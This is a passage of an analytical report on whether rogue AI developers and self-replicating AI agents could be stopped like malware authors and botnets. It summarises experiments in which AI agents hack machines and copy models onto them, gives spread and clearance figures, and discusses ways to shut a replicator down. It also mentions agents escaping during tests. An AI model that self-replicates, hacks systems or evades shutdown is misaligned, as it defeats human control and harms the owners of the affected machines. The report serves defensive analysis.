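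There is some evidence that criminals noticed the takedowns. Vu and colleagues analysed 1,704 posts on a popular hacking forum and more than 34,000 Telegram messages. Messages in the seized booters' channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. Forum users were more worried about arrest than in a similar study five years earlier, and fewer of them thought that booters were legal. But these users are mostly unskilled, and people who rely on crime for a living may be harder to deter. The analysis company Chainalysis initially estimated that ransomware payments fell by 35% in 2024, the year of the LockBit operation. It gave police action as one reason, but more victims were also refusing to pay.

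Carsten Meywirth, head of the cybercrime department at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, also argues that criminals who rebuild after a takedown leave police new leads. Martin reports that in StealC's case, investigators followed the leads to the hosting company, but the November action led to no arrests or charges.

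## Do authors return after being caught, and do others replace them?

Few of the computer offenders whom researchers have followed have a second computer offence on record. But police never learn of most such offences, and no good reoffending figure exists for malware authors. Authors who give up crime may also leave behind working code that others can use. The three men who wrote Mirai, the botnet of hijacked cameras and routers, later helped the FBI, but others kept using the code the men had published to attack websites.

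When malware comes back, the author may have reoffended, the group may have started again under a new name (as Evil Corp did after US sanctions), or a stranger may have reused the code. Imprisoning the author prevents reoffending for a while and can break up a group that depends on that person, but it has no effect on strangers who already have the code.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an author has returned or someone new has taken over. The security company Fortinet concluded that one person was behind Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni, four botnets descended from Mirai, according to SecurityWeek. Anyone who assumed that each botnet name meant a new author would have counted four people instead of one.

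### How many computer offenders reoffend?

The best recent figure comes from a British programme that tries to steer people, mostly teenagers, away from computer crime. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) covers 1,041 people referred to the programme between December 2017 and April 2025, 842 of them under 18. Analysts checked national police records in September 2025, from about five months to nearly eight years after referral. Six people (0.58%) had a later proven offence under the Computer Misuse Act, and 144 (13.8%) had one of any kind.

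The agency, which runs the programme, points out that both figures are about half its benchmarks or lower. Neither benchmark is a real comparison group. For computer offences, the agency used 1.14%, the share of British teenagers who reported persistent cyber-offending in a survey. For all crime, it used 29%, an average of the official reoffending rates for adults and juveniles. Those official rates cover people the courts or police had already punished or cautioned, whereas many people referred to Cyber Prevent had only seemed at risk. The agency does not claim that the programme caused the difference.

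Undetected offences also lower the recorded rate:

recorded rate = share who reoffend × share of those whom the authorities catch and convict

If 10% of the group had gone back to computer crime and the courts had convicted one in 17 of them, the recorded rate would be about 0.6%, which is what the agency found. Convictions could easily be that rare, since British prosecutors bring few cases under the Computer Misuse Act. VU Amsterdam reports that a narrow majority of 892 Dutch computing students surveyed had recently committed some kind of cyber offence. Police may keep a closer watch on people they already know, which would reduce the bias but not remove it.

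Dutch records cover more years but don't provide a reoffending rate either. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) compared 870 adults whom police suspected of a computer crime between 2000 and 2012 with about 1.14 million adults suspected of other crimes. More than half of the 870 had also been suspects in an ordinary crime, such as theft or violence, at some point.

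The researchers then compared different years of each person's life. In years when people lived with a partner and child, their odds of becoming a suspect in a computer crime were 46% lower than in years when they lived alone, while their odds for other crimes were only 19% lower. Having a job or studying made no clear difference to computer crime. In the 2021–22 session, members of the Dutch parliament asked how often people who carry out DDoS attacks reoffend. The government replied that no figures existed, according to the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen.

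One way around the problem is to study offenders who publicise their own crimes. The Dutch crime research institute NSCR describes a study of 66,553 hackers who reported 2.7 million website defacements to an online archive between 2010 and 2017. Most defaced one or a few sites and then stopped, while 2.9% of the hackers carried out 68.5% of the defacements, an average of almost 1,000 each. The study could count someone with several aliases more than once. Since most hackers stop without being arrested, a low reoffending rate after a warning is weak evidence that the warning worked. But arresting a persistent hacker could prevent hundreds of offences.

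It isn't clear how far any of this applies to malware authors. The most common computer crimes in the Dutch records were break-ins, some of which involved only guessing a password, and a conviction under the Computer Misuse Act can be for guessing a password or for writing a worm. Too few malware authors have been convicted to calculate a reliable reoffending rate. Some have gone on to lawful careers. Robert Morris became a professor at MIT, and a German security company hired Sven Jaschan before his trial for writing the Sasser worm.

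### Mirai

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman were about 20 when they ran Mirai. They had started out in a lawful business, ProTraf Solutions, which protected customers from DDoS attacks. The company struggled, and in the spring of 2016 Jha and White began building a botnet that they could rent out for such attacks. Demand came from people who ran Minecraft servers, some of whom earned hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and paid to knock their competitors offline. Elliott Peterson, the FBI agent who led the investigation, described this in a talk reported in TechTarget's *FBI* (2019).

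Police unintentionally helped the group by taking down vDOS, a competing booter, in early September 2016. Peterson said this emboldened Mirai's authors. Later that month the botnet knocked Brian Krebs's website offline for several days.

At the end of September, Jha posted Mirai's source code on a criminal forum. Peterson said the aim was to divert the investigators' attention, because having the code would no longer point to the authors if anyone could get it. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports that the FBI had questioned White and Jha some weeks earlier, although Peterson recalled that the FBI had not known about the group until the attack on Krebs. In either case, the authors kept committing crimes after they feared an investigation, but turned to a less conspicuous one. From December 2016 to February 2017, they infected more than 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, and used them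 for click fraud, which earns advertising money from fake clicks.

The three hid their identities well and even planted a false trail leading to someone in Turkey. But they had bragged to friends, and data from their anonymous accounts helped identify them. Krebs named Jha and White in January 2017, and all three men pleaded guilty that December.

In September 2018 a court in Alaska sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered each to pay $127,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime*). Prosecutors had asked for leniency because the men had helped the FBI identify other criminals and prevent attacks. Jha alone had spent hundreds of hours on this work. The three also built WatchTower, a honeypot for detecting botnets like their own. There is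 no public report that any of them has reoffended.

Mirai grew without them, peaking at about 600,000 infected devices at the end of November 2016, two months after Jha published the code. It fell to about 100,000 by the end of February, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, made many major websites unreachable. Peterson said investigators believed that other people with the code were responsible. A modified version of Mirai caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in November, and police arrested a suspect in February 2017.

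Copies of Mirai continued to spread after the guilty pleas. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018), a security conference presentation, suggests that Mirai made up about 3% of malware samples for internet-connected devices in 2016, 49% in 2017 and 31% in 2018. The number of Mirai samples grew each year, from roughly 400 to 17,000 to 25,000, even though its share fell in 2018, because the total number of samples rose quickly. These are counts of files rather than of infected devices or people involved. But Mirai was still the third most common type of network-layer DDoS attack in early 2025, according to Cloudflare data cited in Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*.

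Publication probably didn't cause all of this. Joven lists four earlier malware programs for such devices whose code had leaked since 2008, so imitators would have had code to work from anyway. Manufacturers also went on selling devices with default passwords that anyone could look up. Mirai's code gave newcomers a better starting point, and researchers could study it too.

Code can also spread without its author's consent. After Zeus's source code leaked in 2011, other criminals used it to build new bank-fraud malware, including Citadel. In 2022 a disgruntled developer leaked the program that LockBit's affiliates used to generate their ransomware, and unrelated criminals began using it in their own attacks.

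### A hacker who reoffended on bail

Arion Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxford, belonged to Lapsus$, a group that broke into technology companies and threatened to publish what it stole. Police arrested him twice in early 2022. They later kept him in a hotel on bail, without his laptop and banned from the internet. That September he broke into the games company Rockstar using a mobile phone, the hotel television and an Amazon Fire Stick, a cheap streaming device. He leaked clips of an unreleased Grand Theft Auto game.

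Doctors found Kurtaj unfit to stand trial because of his autism, but a jury decided that he had committed the acts. In December 2023 a judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely, after hearing that he intended to return to cybercrime as soon as possible. An unsigned essay, Rockstar Files' *Cybercrime Recidivism Risk Argument*, attributes the order to his portable skills, his declared intention and the failure of earlier controls. It concedes that nobody has tested whether portable skills generally lead to high rates of reoffending.

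Mirai's authors had portable skills too. The clearest difference is that they wanted to cooperate, and the FBI gave them interesting work and a way to avoid prison. But cooperation doesn't always prevent further crime. Albert Gonzalez, an American hacker, became a paid informant for the US Secret Service after his arrest in 2003, but helped steal tens of millions of payment card numbers while he was informing. He received a 20-year sentence in 2010.

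### Warnings, visits and diversion

The best evidence that a warning can reduce attacks comes from an advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018 the National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for DDoS services that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues summarise an earlier evaluation, which found that the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its apparent effect disappeared soon after it ended.

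The comparison with other countries helps rule out a worldwide change in the supply of booters or the demand for them, which should have shown up elsewhere too. But something else in Britain could have held attacks down, and similar adverts in other European countries had mixed short-term results. The adverts probably worked best on the many booter customers who didn't realise they were about to break the law. A similar advert aimed at would-be builders of dangerous agents would have to name an offence, but simply building such an agent usually isn't one in the United States.

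The effect of police visits is harder to judge. After the booter seizures of December 2022, British police warned a small number of people in person for registering on the agency's fake booters. The visits coincided with the seizures and more adverts, so their effects can't be separated.

Diversion schemes do more than warn people. Cyber Prevent officers assess why someone is offending, involve parents or schools, and suggest lawful outlets such as competitions, courses and jobs. The closest thing to a proper test of diversion is a review of many studies of ordinary youth crime, cited by the National Crime Agency, which found that young people whom police divert from the courts reoffend 13% less than those who go through them.

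An effect of that size would reduce the official juvenile reoffending rate from 32.9% to 28.6%. The rate among Cyber Prevent's juveniles was 15.1%, so an average diversion effect would explain only about a quarter of the gap. Most of those referred were probably at low risk to begin with, though the programme may instead be unusually effective.

### Does the motive matter?

Most of this evidence concerns people who weren't mainly after money. CEP, a European probation organisation, summarises research in which cyber-offenders most often gave curiosity and learning as their motives and almost never mentioned money. Cyber Prevent had less success with people who had a record of crime for profit. Six of the 15 people who had previously committed fraud by false representation (40%) reoffended, compared with 13% of everyone else. That is a small sample, but officers in the programme also thought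 that offenders who wanted money needed a different approach.

Diversion is therefore most promising for a rogue developer driven by curiosity, who might accept a chance to study replicators lawfully on isolated machines. If the developer refused, the visit would still put a warning on record, which would help prosecutors prove later that the developer knew of the danger.

Profit-seekers are less likely to be interested in a course or a competition, but police can make their crimes less profitable. Neither approach would work well on someone who believes that AI ought to replace humanity, because that person may be willing to go to prison for that belief. Police could still stop them with an arrest, but the threat of arrest would deter them less. Developers who act out of spite are harder to predict. Revenge and anger motivate some internet crimes, according to research that CEP summarises,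 and such feelings may pass, so even a short delay could help. None of these studies followed people who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

A warning can also prompt a developer to publish the model. Mirai's creators published their code because they feared investigators, and an AI developer could upload a model's weights within hours of learning about an investigation. Police visits are safest early on, before the developer has anything dangerous to publish. After that, police would do better to seize every copy they can find before the developer learns of the investigation.

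### What an arrest is worth once the weights are public

Police may prevent nearly all the harm if they arrest a developer who hasn't shared the weights and seize every copy. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, an arrest prevents only what the developer would have done next, such as improving the agent or launching more copies. A hosting site can slow the spread by deleting its own copy, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

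Published weights might attract fewer users than Mirai did, because a capable model needs expensive processors. But a model isn't tied to one weakness such as default passwords, so patching would do less to make it obsolete.

An arrest could still be useful after publication. The developer's records might show who else was involved and how the agent chooses its targets, and a developer who cooperated could help defenders as Mirai's authors did. An arrest would achieve least against someone like the man in Manchester, who cheaply adapts a public model. Other people could repeat his work without seeing his files, and if he went to prison for five years, much more capable models would probably be free to download by the time he got out.

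## Could a released AI be shut down as a botnet is?

Arresting the developer does not stop an agent that is already running, and who can switch it off depends mostly on where its model runs. A company that hosts the model can cut the agent off within minutes of identifying the account. If the model runs on rented servers, the hosting companies can disconnect it, usually within days. An agent that copies itself onto hijacked machines would be much harder to stop, because responders would have to clean up machines faster than it infected new ones. There is no public report of such an agent spreading outside a laboratory, but by late 2026 researchers had tested most of the parts.

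### What the agent depends on

An agent is usually a fairly small program that sends text to a model and carries out the replies. If the model runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI, every request goes through that company. If the company closes the account, the program stays on the user's computer but gets no more replies to carry out. Closing an account takes minutes, but finding all the accounts can take longer. Anthropic took ten days to ban the accounts behind the Chinese espionage campaign it noticed in September 2025.

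The operator can also switch to another company's model. CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that researchers described in September 2026, queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before choosing its next action. It can continue if one of the services fails, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Companies in China, France and the United States might all have to act to cut it off.

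If the agent runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the model's maker cannot turn it off. The hosting company can disconnect the server immediately, but investigators first have to trace it and persuade the company or get a court order, perhaps in another country. They would want to disable all the agent's servers at once, as in a botnet takedown, because a surviving copy could rent replacements. Freezing the agent's funds would not stop the servers until the next bills were due.

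A replicator on hijacked machines doesn't have to pay for computing, and the owners don't know it is there. Police can use a sinkhole against a replicator only if it takes orders from a command server. Otherwise, responders have to reach each machine through its owner, manufacturer or internet provider.

The times in this table are rough estimates based on the botnet cases. They start when defenders have identified the system.

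| System | Who can switch it off | Likely time | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that calls a hosted model | The company that hosts the model | Minutes to days | A new account, or another company's model |
| Agent with open weights on rented servers | Hosting companies, sometimes under a court order | Hours to weeks, or longer if a host refuses | A copy elsewhere with money to rent servers |
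| Replicator on hijacked machines | Many separate owners and internet providers | Months or years to remove every copy | Any surviving copy |

### Can a model break in and copy itself?

Researchers began with the easier question of whether a model can copy itself on a computer it already controls. At Fudan University in Shanghai, open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba did this in 50% and 90% of trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of that work, found gaps in the statistics and noted that the copies ran on a separate filesystem. The Fudan researchers later tested 32 models, again without requiring them to break into another computer, and 11 copied themselves.

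Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute used a broader definition in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them elsewhere and keeping them running for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly.

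In May 2026 the safety group Palisade Research published a test in which Air and colleagues told agents to break into another computer, install a model there and start a working copy of the agent. The best agent's success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Min (2026) reported in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that this was said to be the first known demonstration of its kind. Each copy could go on to attack another machine. A successful copy took about 50 minutes, according to the website Live in the Future.

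The targets were deliberately vulnerable and had GPUs that could run a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81% success rate, but it was installing Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than copying itself, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own systems. When Qwen models did the hacking, they succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts, so a chain that began with Claude might have slowed down after the first copy.

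Experts disagree about how much this matters. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is close to the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the study more as evidence of improving hacking tools than of AI escaping human control. That distinction matters little if a rogue developer wants a replicator, because the developer can tell the tool to replicate.

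### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto, built an AI-driven worm that had to find its own way through a network. They set up 33 virtual machines to imitate a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and isolated them from the internet. The worm started on one machine and ran for seven days without human help. They repeated this 15 times.

On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines (62%). In the longest chains, copies made further copies seven times in succession. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU.

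Most individual attacks failed. The newsletter Import AI (2026) breaks an attack into three steps. The worm found the weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it about 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time. Multiplying these gives:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

The worm overcame this partly by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, at least one of three attempts on the same machine would succeed 75% of the time. In practice, repeated attempts helped less on machines that were harder to infect.

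The researchers also gave the worm considerable help. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm had ready-made tools for copying itself, and in the main experiments the researchers provided a shared pool of GPUs for the copies. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm installed the model and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%).

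Copies of the worm on machines without a GPU sent their queries to copies that had one, and could switch to another if that machine disappeared. If responders disabled all the GPU machines, the other copies would have no model to query. This would stop the worm, although Guan and colleagues conclude that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not. Only five of the 33 machines were designated as GPU machines, so responders might do best to start with those.

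*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate secretly. Administrators can still block its routes with ordinary defences such as dividing a network into separate sections, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing patches. But the worm used public security notices to exploit three weaknesses disclosed after its model was trained. It took full control of machines with those weaknesses in 41 of 67 attempts. Administrators might therefore have only days to install a patch.

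### TV boxes and other household devices

Few homes have a data-centre GPU. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a replicator could run on cheap household devices instead. They work for Anthropic, which published the study in October.

They began by buying 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No box had enough memory for Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, so they spread it across all 15. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-word answer takes about 17 minutes.

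In another test, a nine-billion-parameter model had to get an AI model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware and succeeded on eight. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that the small model did better when it had notes from earlier attempts. Its success rate was 45% in the first generation and between 61% and 84% in later ones. Letting it consult Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because it couldn't come up with useful questions.

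The researchers then combined the steps on an isolated network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

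GLM-5.2 directed the spread but installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The experiment therefore didn't produce a small model that could replicate without the large one. The devices also required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

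They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate, and think small replicators may be possible soon after. Such a replicator would have no central point to shut off, but its numbers might take days to double. The forecast seems plausible for models close to 30 billion parameters, but the smallest models have much further to go. Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model followed his rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

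### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

As of early December 2026, no public report describes a replicator that carried its own model from one victim's machine to another. The closest cases are the escapes of mid-2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers one set of them. But those agents depended on models their developers were running, so the developers could stop the agents by ending the tests.

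CLOSEDQUORUM also depends on hosted models, and it is unclear whether anyone has used it against real victims. The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring, because people who found a replicator on neglected devices might mistake it for an ordinary botnet.

### How fast would responders have to work?

If a replicator's numbers double every three days and nothing limits its growth, the number of infected machines after t days is:

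starting number × 2^(t/3)

This is growth of 26% from one day to the next. The equivalent continuous rate is ln 2 ÷ 3 = 0.231, or about 23% a day. It is lower because new copies start making copies of their own during the day.

If responders clear a share p of the infected machines at the end of each day, the total shrinks only if:

1.26 × (1 − p) < 1

Responders must therefore clear more than 20.6% of the infected machines each day (p > 20.6%). That is more than 206 machines a day if a thousand are infected and more than 206,000 a day if a million are, and responders have to keep up that rate.

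During a six-week delay, the number of infected machines would double 14 times, from 100 to about 1.6 million. If responders then started clearing 30% of the infected machines a day, the total would fall by only 12% a day, because the replicator would still be spreading. It would take almost four months to get down to the last machine.

These results depend heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Daily clearance needed | Growth in six weeks without limits |
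|---|---|---|
| 1 day | More than 50% | Over 4 trillion times |
| 3 days | More than 21% | 16,384 times |
| 7 days | More than 9% | 64 times |

The first row is impossible in practice, because the replicator would run out of machines long before then. But the table shows why slowing a replicator is worthwhile even if nobody can stop it. If internet providers blocked half of all new infections, a three-day doubling time would become six days, and the clearance needed would fall to 11% a day.

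Past clean-ups were mostly slower than this. Mirai shrank by an average of about 2% a day in the three months after its peak. It was still infecting new devices then, so owners must have been clearing it from more than 2% of infected devices a day.

A better guide is *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019), which reports a trial with a Dutch internet provider and 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. When the provider cut customers off from most of the internet and told them how to fix the problem, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. That is about 16.5% of remaining infections a day, not quite enough to offset a doubling every three days. But a quarantined device can't easily infect others even before its owner cleans it, so quarantine might slow the spread more than this figure suggests.

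In the trial, emails alone made no measurable difference. Among customers who received no warning, 58% to 74% of infections disappeared anyway, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai. A replicator that survived a restart would be harder to remove.

Epidemiologists describe the same problem with a reproduction number, the average number of others that each infected machine infects before responders clean or disconnect it. An outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1. With a three-day doubling time, each machine infects another about every 4.3 days on average, so responders have to clean or disconnect the average machine sooner than that.

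### What would limit the growth

A real replicator would start to slow down long before it infected every vulnerable machine, because more and more of its attempts would hit machines it had already infected. If two million devices were vulnerable and the replicator started on 100, the standard equation for limited growth gives about 900,000 infected devices after six weeks, compared with 1.6 million under unlimited growth. That is still a large number, so the limited supply of devices would offer little protection in the first month.

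Computing power is a tighter limit. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. If every 15 boxes ran one copy of the Gemma model, the network could run about 133,000 copies. But the devices' combined computing power would equal only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. Five ordinary AI servers hold that many. The infected devices could still do harm that requires little computation, such as flooding websites with traffic, as Mirai did.

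Slow hardware also makes it harder to recover from errors. At 0.39 tokens a second, 15 boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 words. An agent can easily use that much on failed commands. If a task has eight steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task on 43% of attempts. The Toronto worm could make up for such failures by making many attempts on fast GPUs, but a copy spread across TV boxes might manage only one or two attempts a day.

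Copying a released AI would also create a lot of network traffic. Even compressed, an eight-billion-parameter model takes up about four gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as WannaCry. Sending it over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second would take nearly half an hour. Stanciuc reports that each new copy would probably take a day or more in all, and that internet providers could notice large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate. They could then quarantine those customers.

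Patching would help least on the cheapest devices, whose makers often provide no updates. Britain has banned weak default passwords on new smart devices, but older devices will stay in people's homes for years. Businesses with full-time administrators can patch much faster, though many still take longer to fix a flaw than a worm that reads security notices would take to exploit it.

Early growth may not be exponential. The Toronto worm's numbers rose roughly in a straight line, then levelled off as it ran out of easy targets. The 33-machine network is too small to show what would happen on the internet, but the result is a reason not to treat the factor of 16,384 as a forecast.

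### Would defenders find it familiar?

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, dismissed the Anthropic study on X. He wrote that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still hadn't shown what the study's title suggested.

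He is right that the study shows very little about breaking in. But the agents in the Palisade and Toronto experiments had to break in, and they often succeeded. A rogue developer would launch the agent and tell it to spread, as the researchers did, so those features don't make the test unrealistic. A more serious gap is that no single published experiment has shown a small model breaking into defended machines, installing itself on cheap hardware and repeating the process from there.

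Sceptics can also point out that such a system would be conspicuous, because it would send very large files, keep processors busy and make thousands of failed attempts to get into other machines. Two-thirds of the Toronto worm's failed exploits came from faulty attack code, and failures like these tend to leave traces in a victim's logs that security companies already look for. According to another study cited by Live Science, copying ability alone does not make an AI system dangerous, and its goals, persistence and access to tools and networks matter much more.

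The counterargument is that an AI replicator could adapt to whatever defenders did. Guan and colleagues saw their worm rewrite its own code several times after failures, and they had deliberately given it no means of hiding. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download a model from a public site instead of copying it from one victim to the next. Internet providers would then see fewer unusual transfers between customers, although the site's operators might notice thousands of TV boxes requesting the same model.

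But adaptation can't do much to reduce a model's size or the processing power needed to run it. Defenders who monitor traffic and processor use therefore have a good chance of catching a replicator on a company network. The chance is much lower on a TV box that nobody checks after setting it up.

### Emergency measures

If a replicator kept growing despite ordinary clean-up, governments could consider more drastic steps. The mildest is to have internet providers block the traffic it uses to spread. This helped against the Slammer worm in 2003, because Slammer always attacked the same database service in the same way. A replicator that changed its methods would be harder to block without also blocking lawful traffic.

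A government could order cloud companies to suspend GPU customers they can't identify. This might quickly stop agents on rented servers in that country, but it would also interrupt a lot of legitimate research and business. It would not affect hijacked household devices, or servers in countries that refused to join in.

Shutting down a country's internet would be far more expensive. Egypt's government cut off most of the country for five days in 2011, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. Rich countries now depend on the internet much more than Egypt did then. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, even though most of the internet was working normally.

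A shutdown would also achieve less than its cost suggests. Stopping all spread for five days would prevent 1.7 doublings of a replicator that doubles every three days, leaving the outbreak about a third of the size it would otherwise have reached. Starting the response five days earlier would have the same benefit. The replicator would still be on the infected machines when the connection came back. Responders could use the pause to clean those machines, but they normally send patches and instructions over the internet. During the Morris worm outbreak, some sites disconnected to keep the worm out and then couldn't receive the fixes.

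Vermeer (2025), of the American research institute RAND, studied the most extreme options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered a worldwide internet shutdown, high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. None offers a dependable way to stop an AI that has spread around the world. A worldwide shutdown would need many governments and companies to act together. The pulse could disable power grids, and with them water supplies and hospitals, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack. The explosions would almost certainly do more harm than any replicator researchers have tested so far.

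Hunting programs look more practical. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses, and Import AI expects attacking and defending agents to become a normal part of the internet. But releasing such a program without the owners' permission has caused harm before. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm from infected computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its traffic disrupted networks at Air Canada and the US Navy. An AI version could make mistakes that are harder to predict, such as deleting software that a hospital needs. Companies can avoid most of this risk by running patching agents on their own networks, where they can test the agents first and switch them off, but this wouldn't protect the household devices where a replicator would be hardest to find.

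## Which rogue developers could be stopped in time?

Police and regulators are most likely to stop a dangerous agent before its release if the developer is a registered company and the law lets them intervene. They are least likely to stop an individual who quietly adapts a public model at home. They might still identify and arrest that person after the agent had attacked enough victims, but probably too late to prevent most of the damage.

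### Testing the comparison with malware

The biggest difference in the police's favour is that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that outsiders can find the site, whereas a malware author can work on an ordinary laptop. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite images reliably reveal a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its size. At 1,000 H100s the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The need for computing power therefore makes someone who trains a large model easier to stop than a malware author, but it hardly helps police stop the man in Manchester, who rents eight GPUs.

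This advantage shrinks as models become cheaper to run. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner observes that a capability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Open-weight models are also catching up. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the leading ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. (Some open models are still out of most people's reach. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its Kimi K3.)

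Most malware authors want money, so investigators can trace payments and question customers. A rogue developer who acts out of curiosity, spite or ideology may never receive a payment, which makes them harder to find. Such people are probably much rarer than thieves. Punishment can't deter the AI agent once nobody controls it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an adversary who weighs consequences and changes course to avoid punishment.

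A replicator's developer is harder to stop in time because the harm could spread so quickly. In recent famous malware cases, investigators have taken at least five months to name the author, while a replicator that doubled every three days could infect a huge number of machines in six weeks. Malware such as the Slammer worm has also spread fast, but an agent that changes its methods would be harder to block.

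Releasing an AI model is also harder to undo. A bank can refund stolen money, and an owner can wipe an infected computer, but nobody can recall published weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person who removes a model's safeguards can pass the result to many others. Leaked malware code creates the same problem, as the copies of Mirai showed, but security patches make old malware obsolete sooner than they would make a general-purpose model obsolete.

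Thousands of people can adapt existing malware, but probably far fewer could assemble a replicator that works against defended machines, which helps the police for now. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that AI tools can already carry out nearly every stage of a cyberattack, and that the main remaining task is to combine them into a reliable system. If they are right, later builders will need less skill, and the police may lose this advantage.

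Rogue AI developers can claim a lawful purpose more easily than malware authors can, because an AI agent with hacking skills could belong to a security company. To tell whether the purpose is lawful, police may need to read the developer's messages or the agent's instructions, and they need grounds for suspicion before they can read either.

AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face used it to analyse its break-in within hours. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software weaknesses found with AI and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly these weaknesses get fixed. Attackers benefit from cheap AI too. The AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek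 V4-Pro. AI therefore probably makes attacks on well-defended organisations easier to stop, but may make attacks on a small firm that nobody is monitoring harder to stop.

The malware record probably understates the chance of catching developers who train large models and overstates the chance of catching those who adapt public ones. The need for compute and the shortage of skilled builders help the police most, but both are likely to lessen.

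### Four developers and five outcomes

The table assumes that each developer builds an agent capable of serious harm and tries to release it. "Likely" means a chance above two in three, "unlikely" means below one in three, and "uncertain" covers everything in between. The ratings are rough judgements based on the malware record and the laboratory incidents of 2026, because there are too few cases of rogue AI developers to calculate rates.

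| Outcome | Lone individual | Criminal group | Registered company | State-sheltered laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed before release | Unlikely: uses little compute and has no staff | Uncertain: members or customers may talk | Likely: staff, suppliers and regulators can see the work | Uncertain: spies may find a large site, but staff rarely defect |
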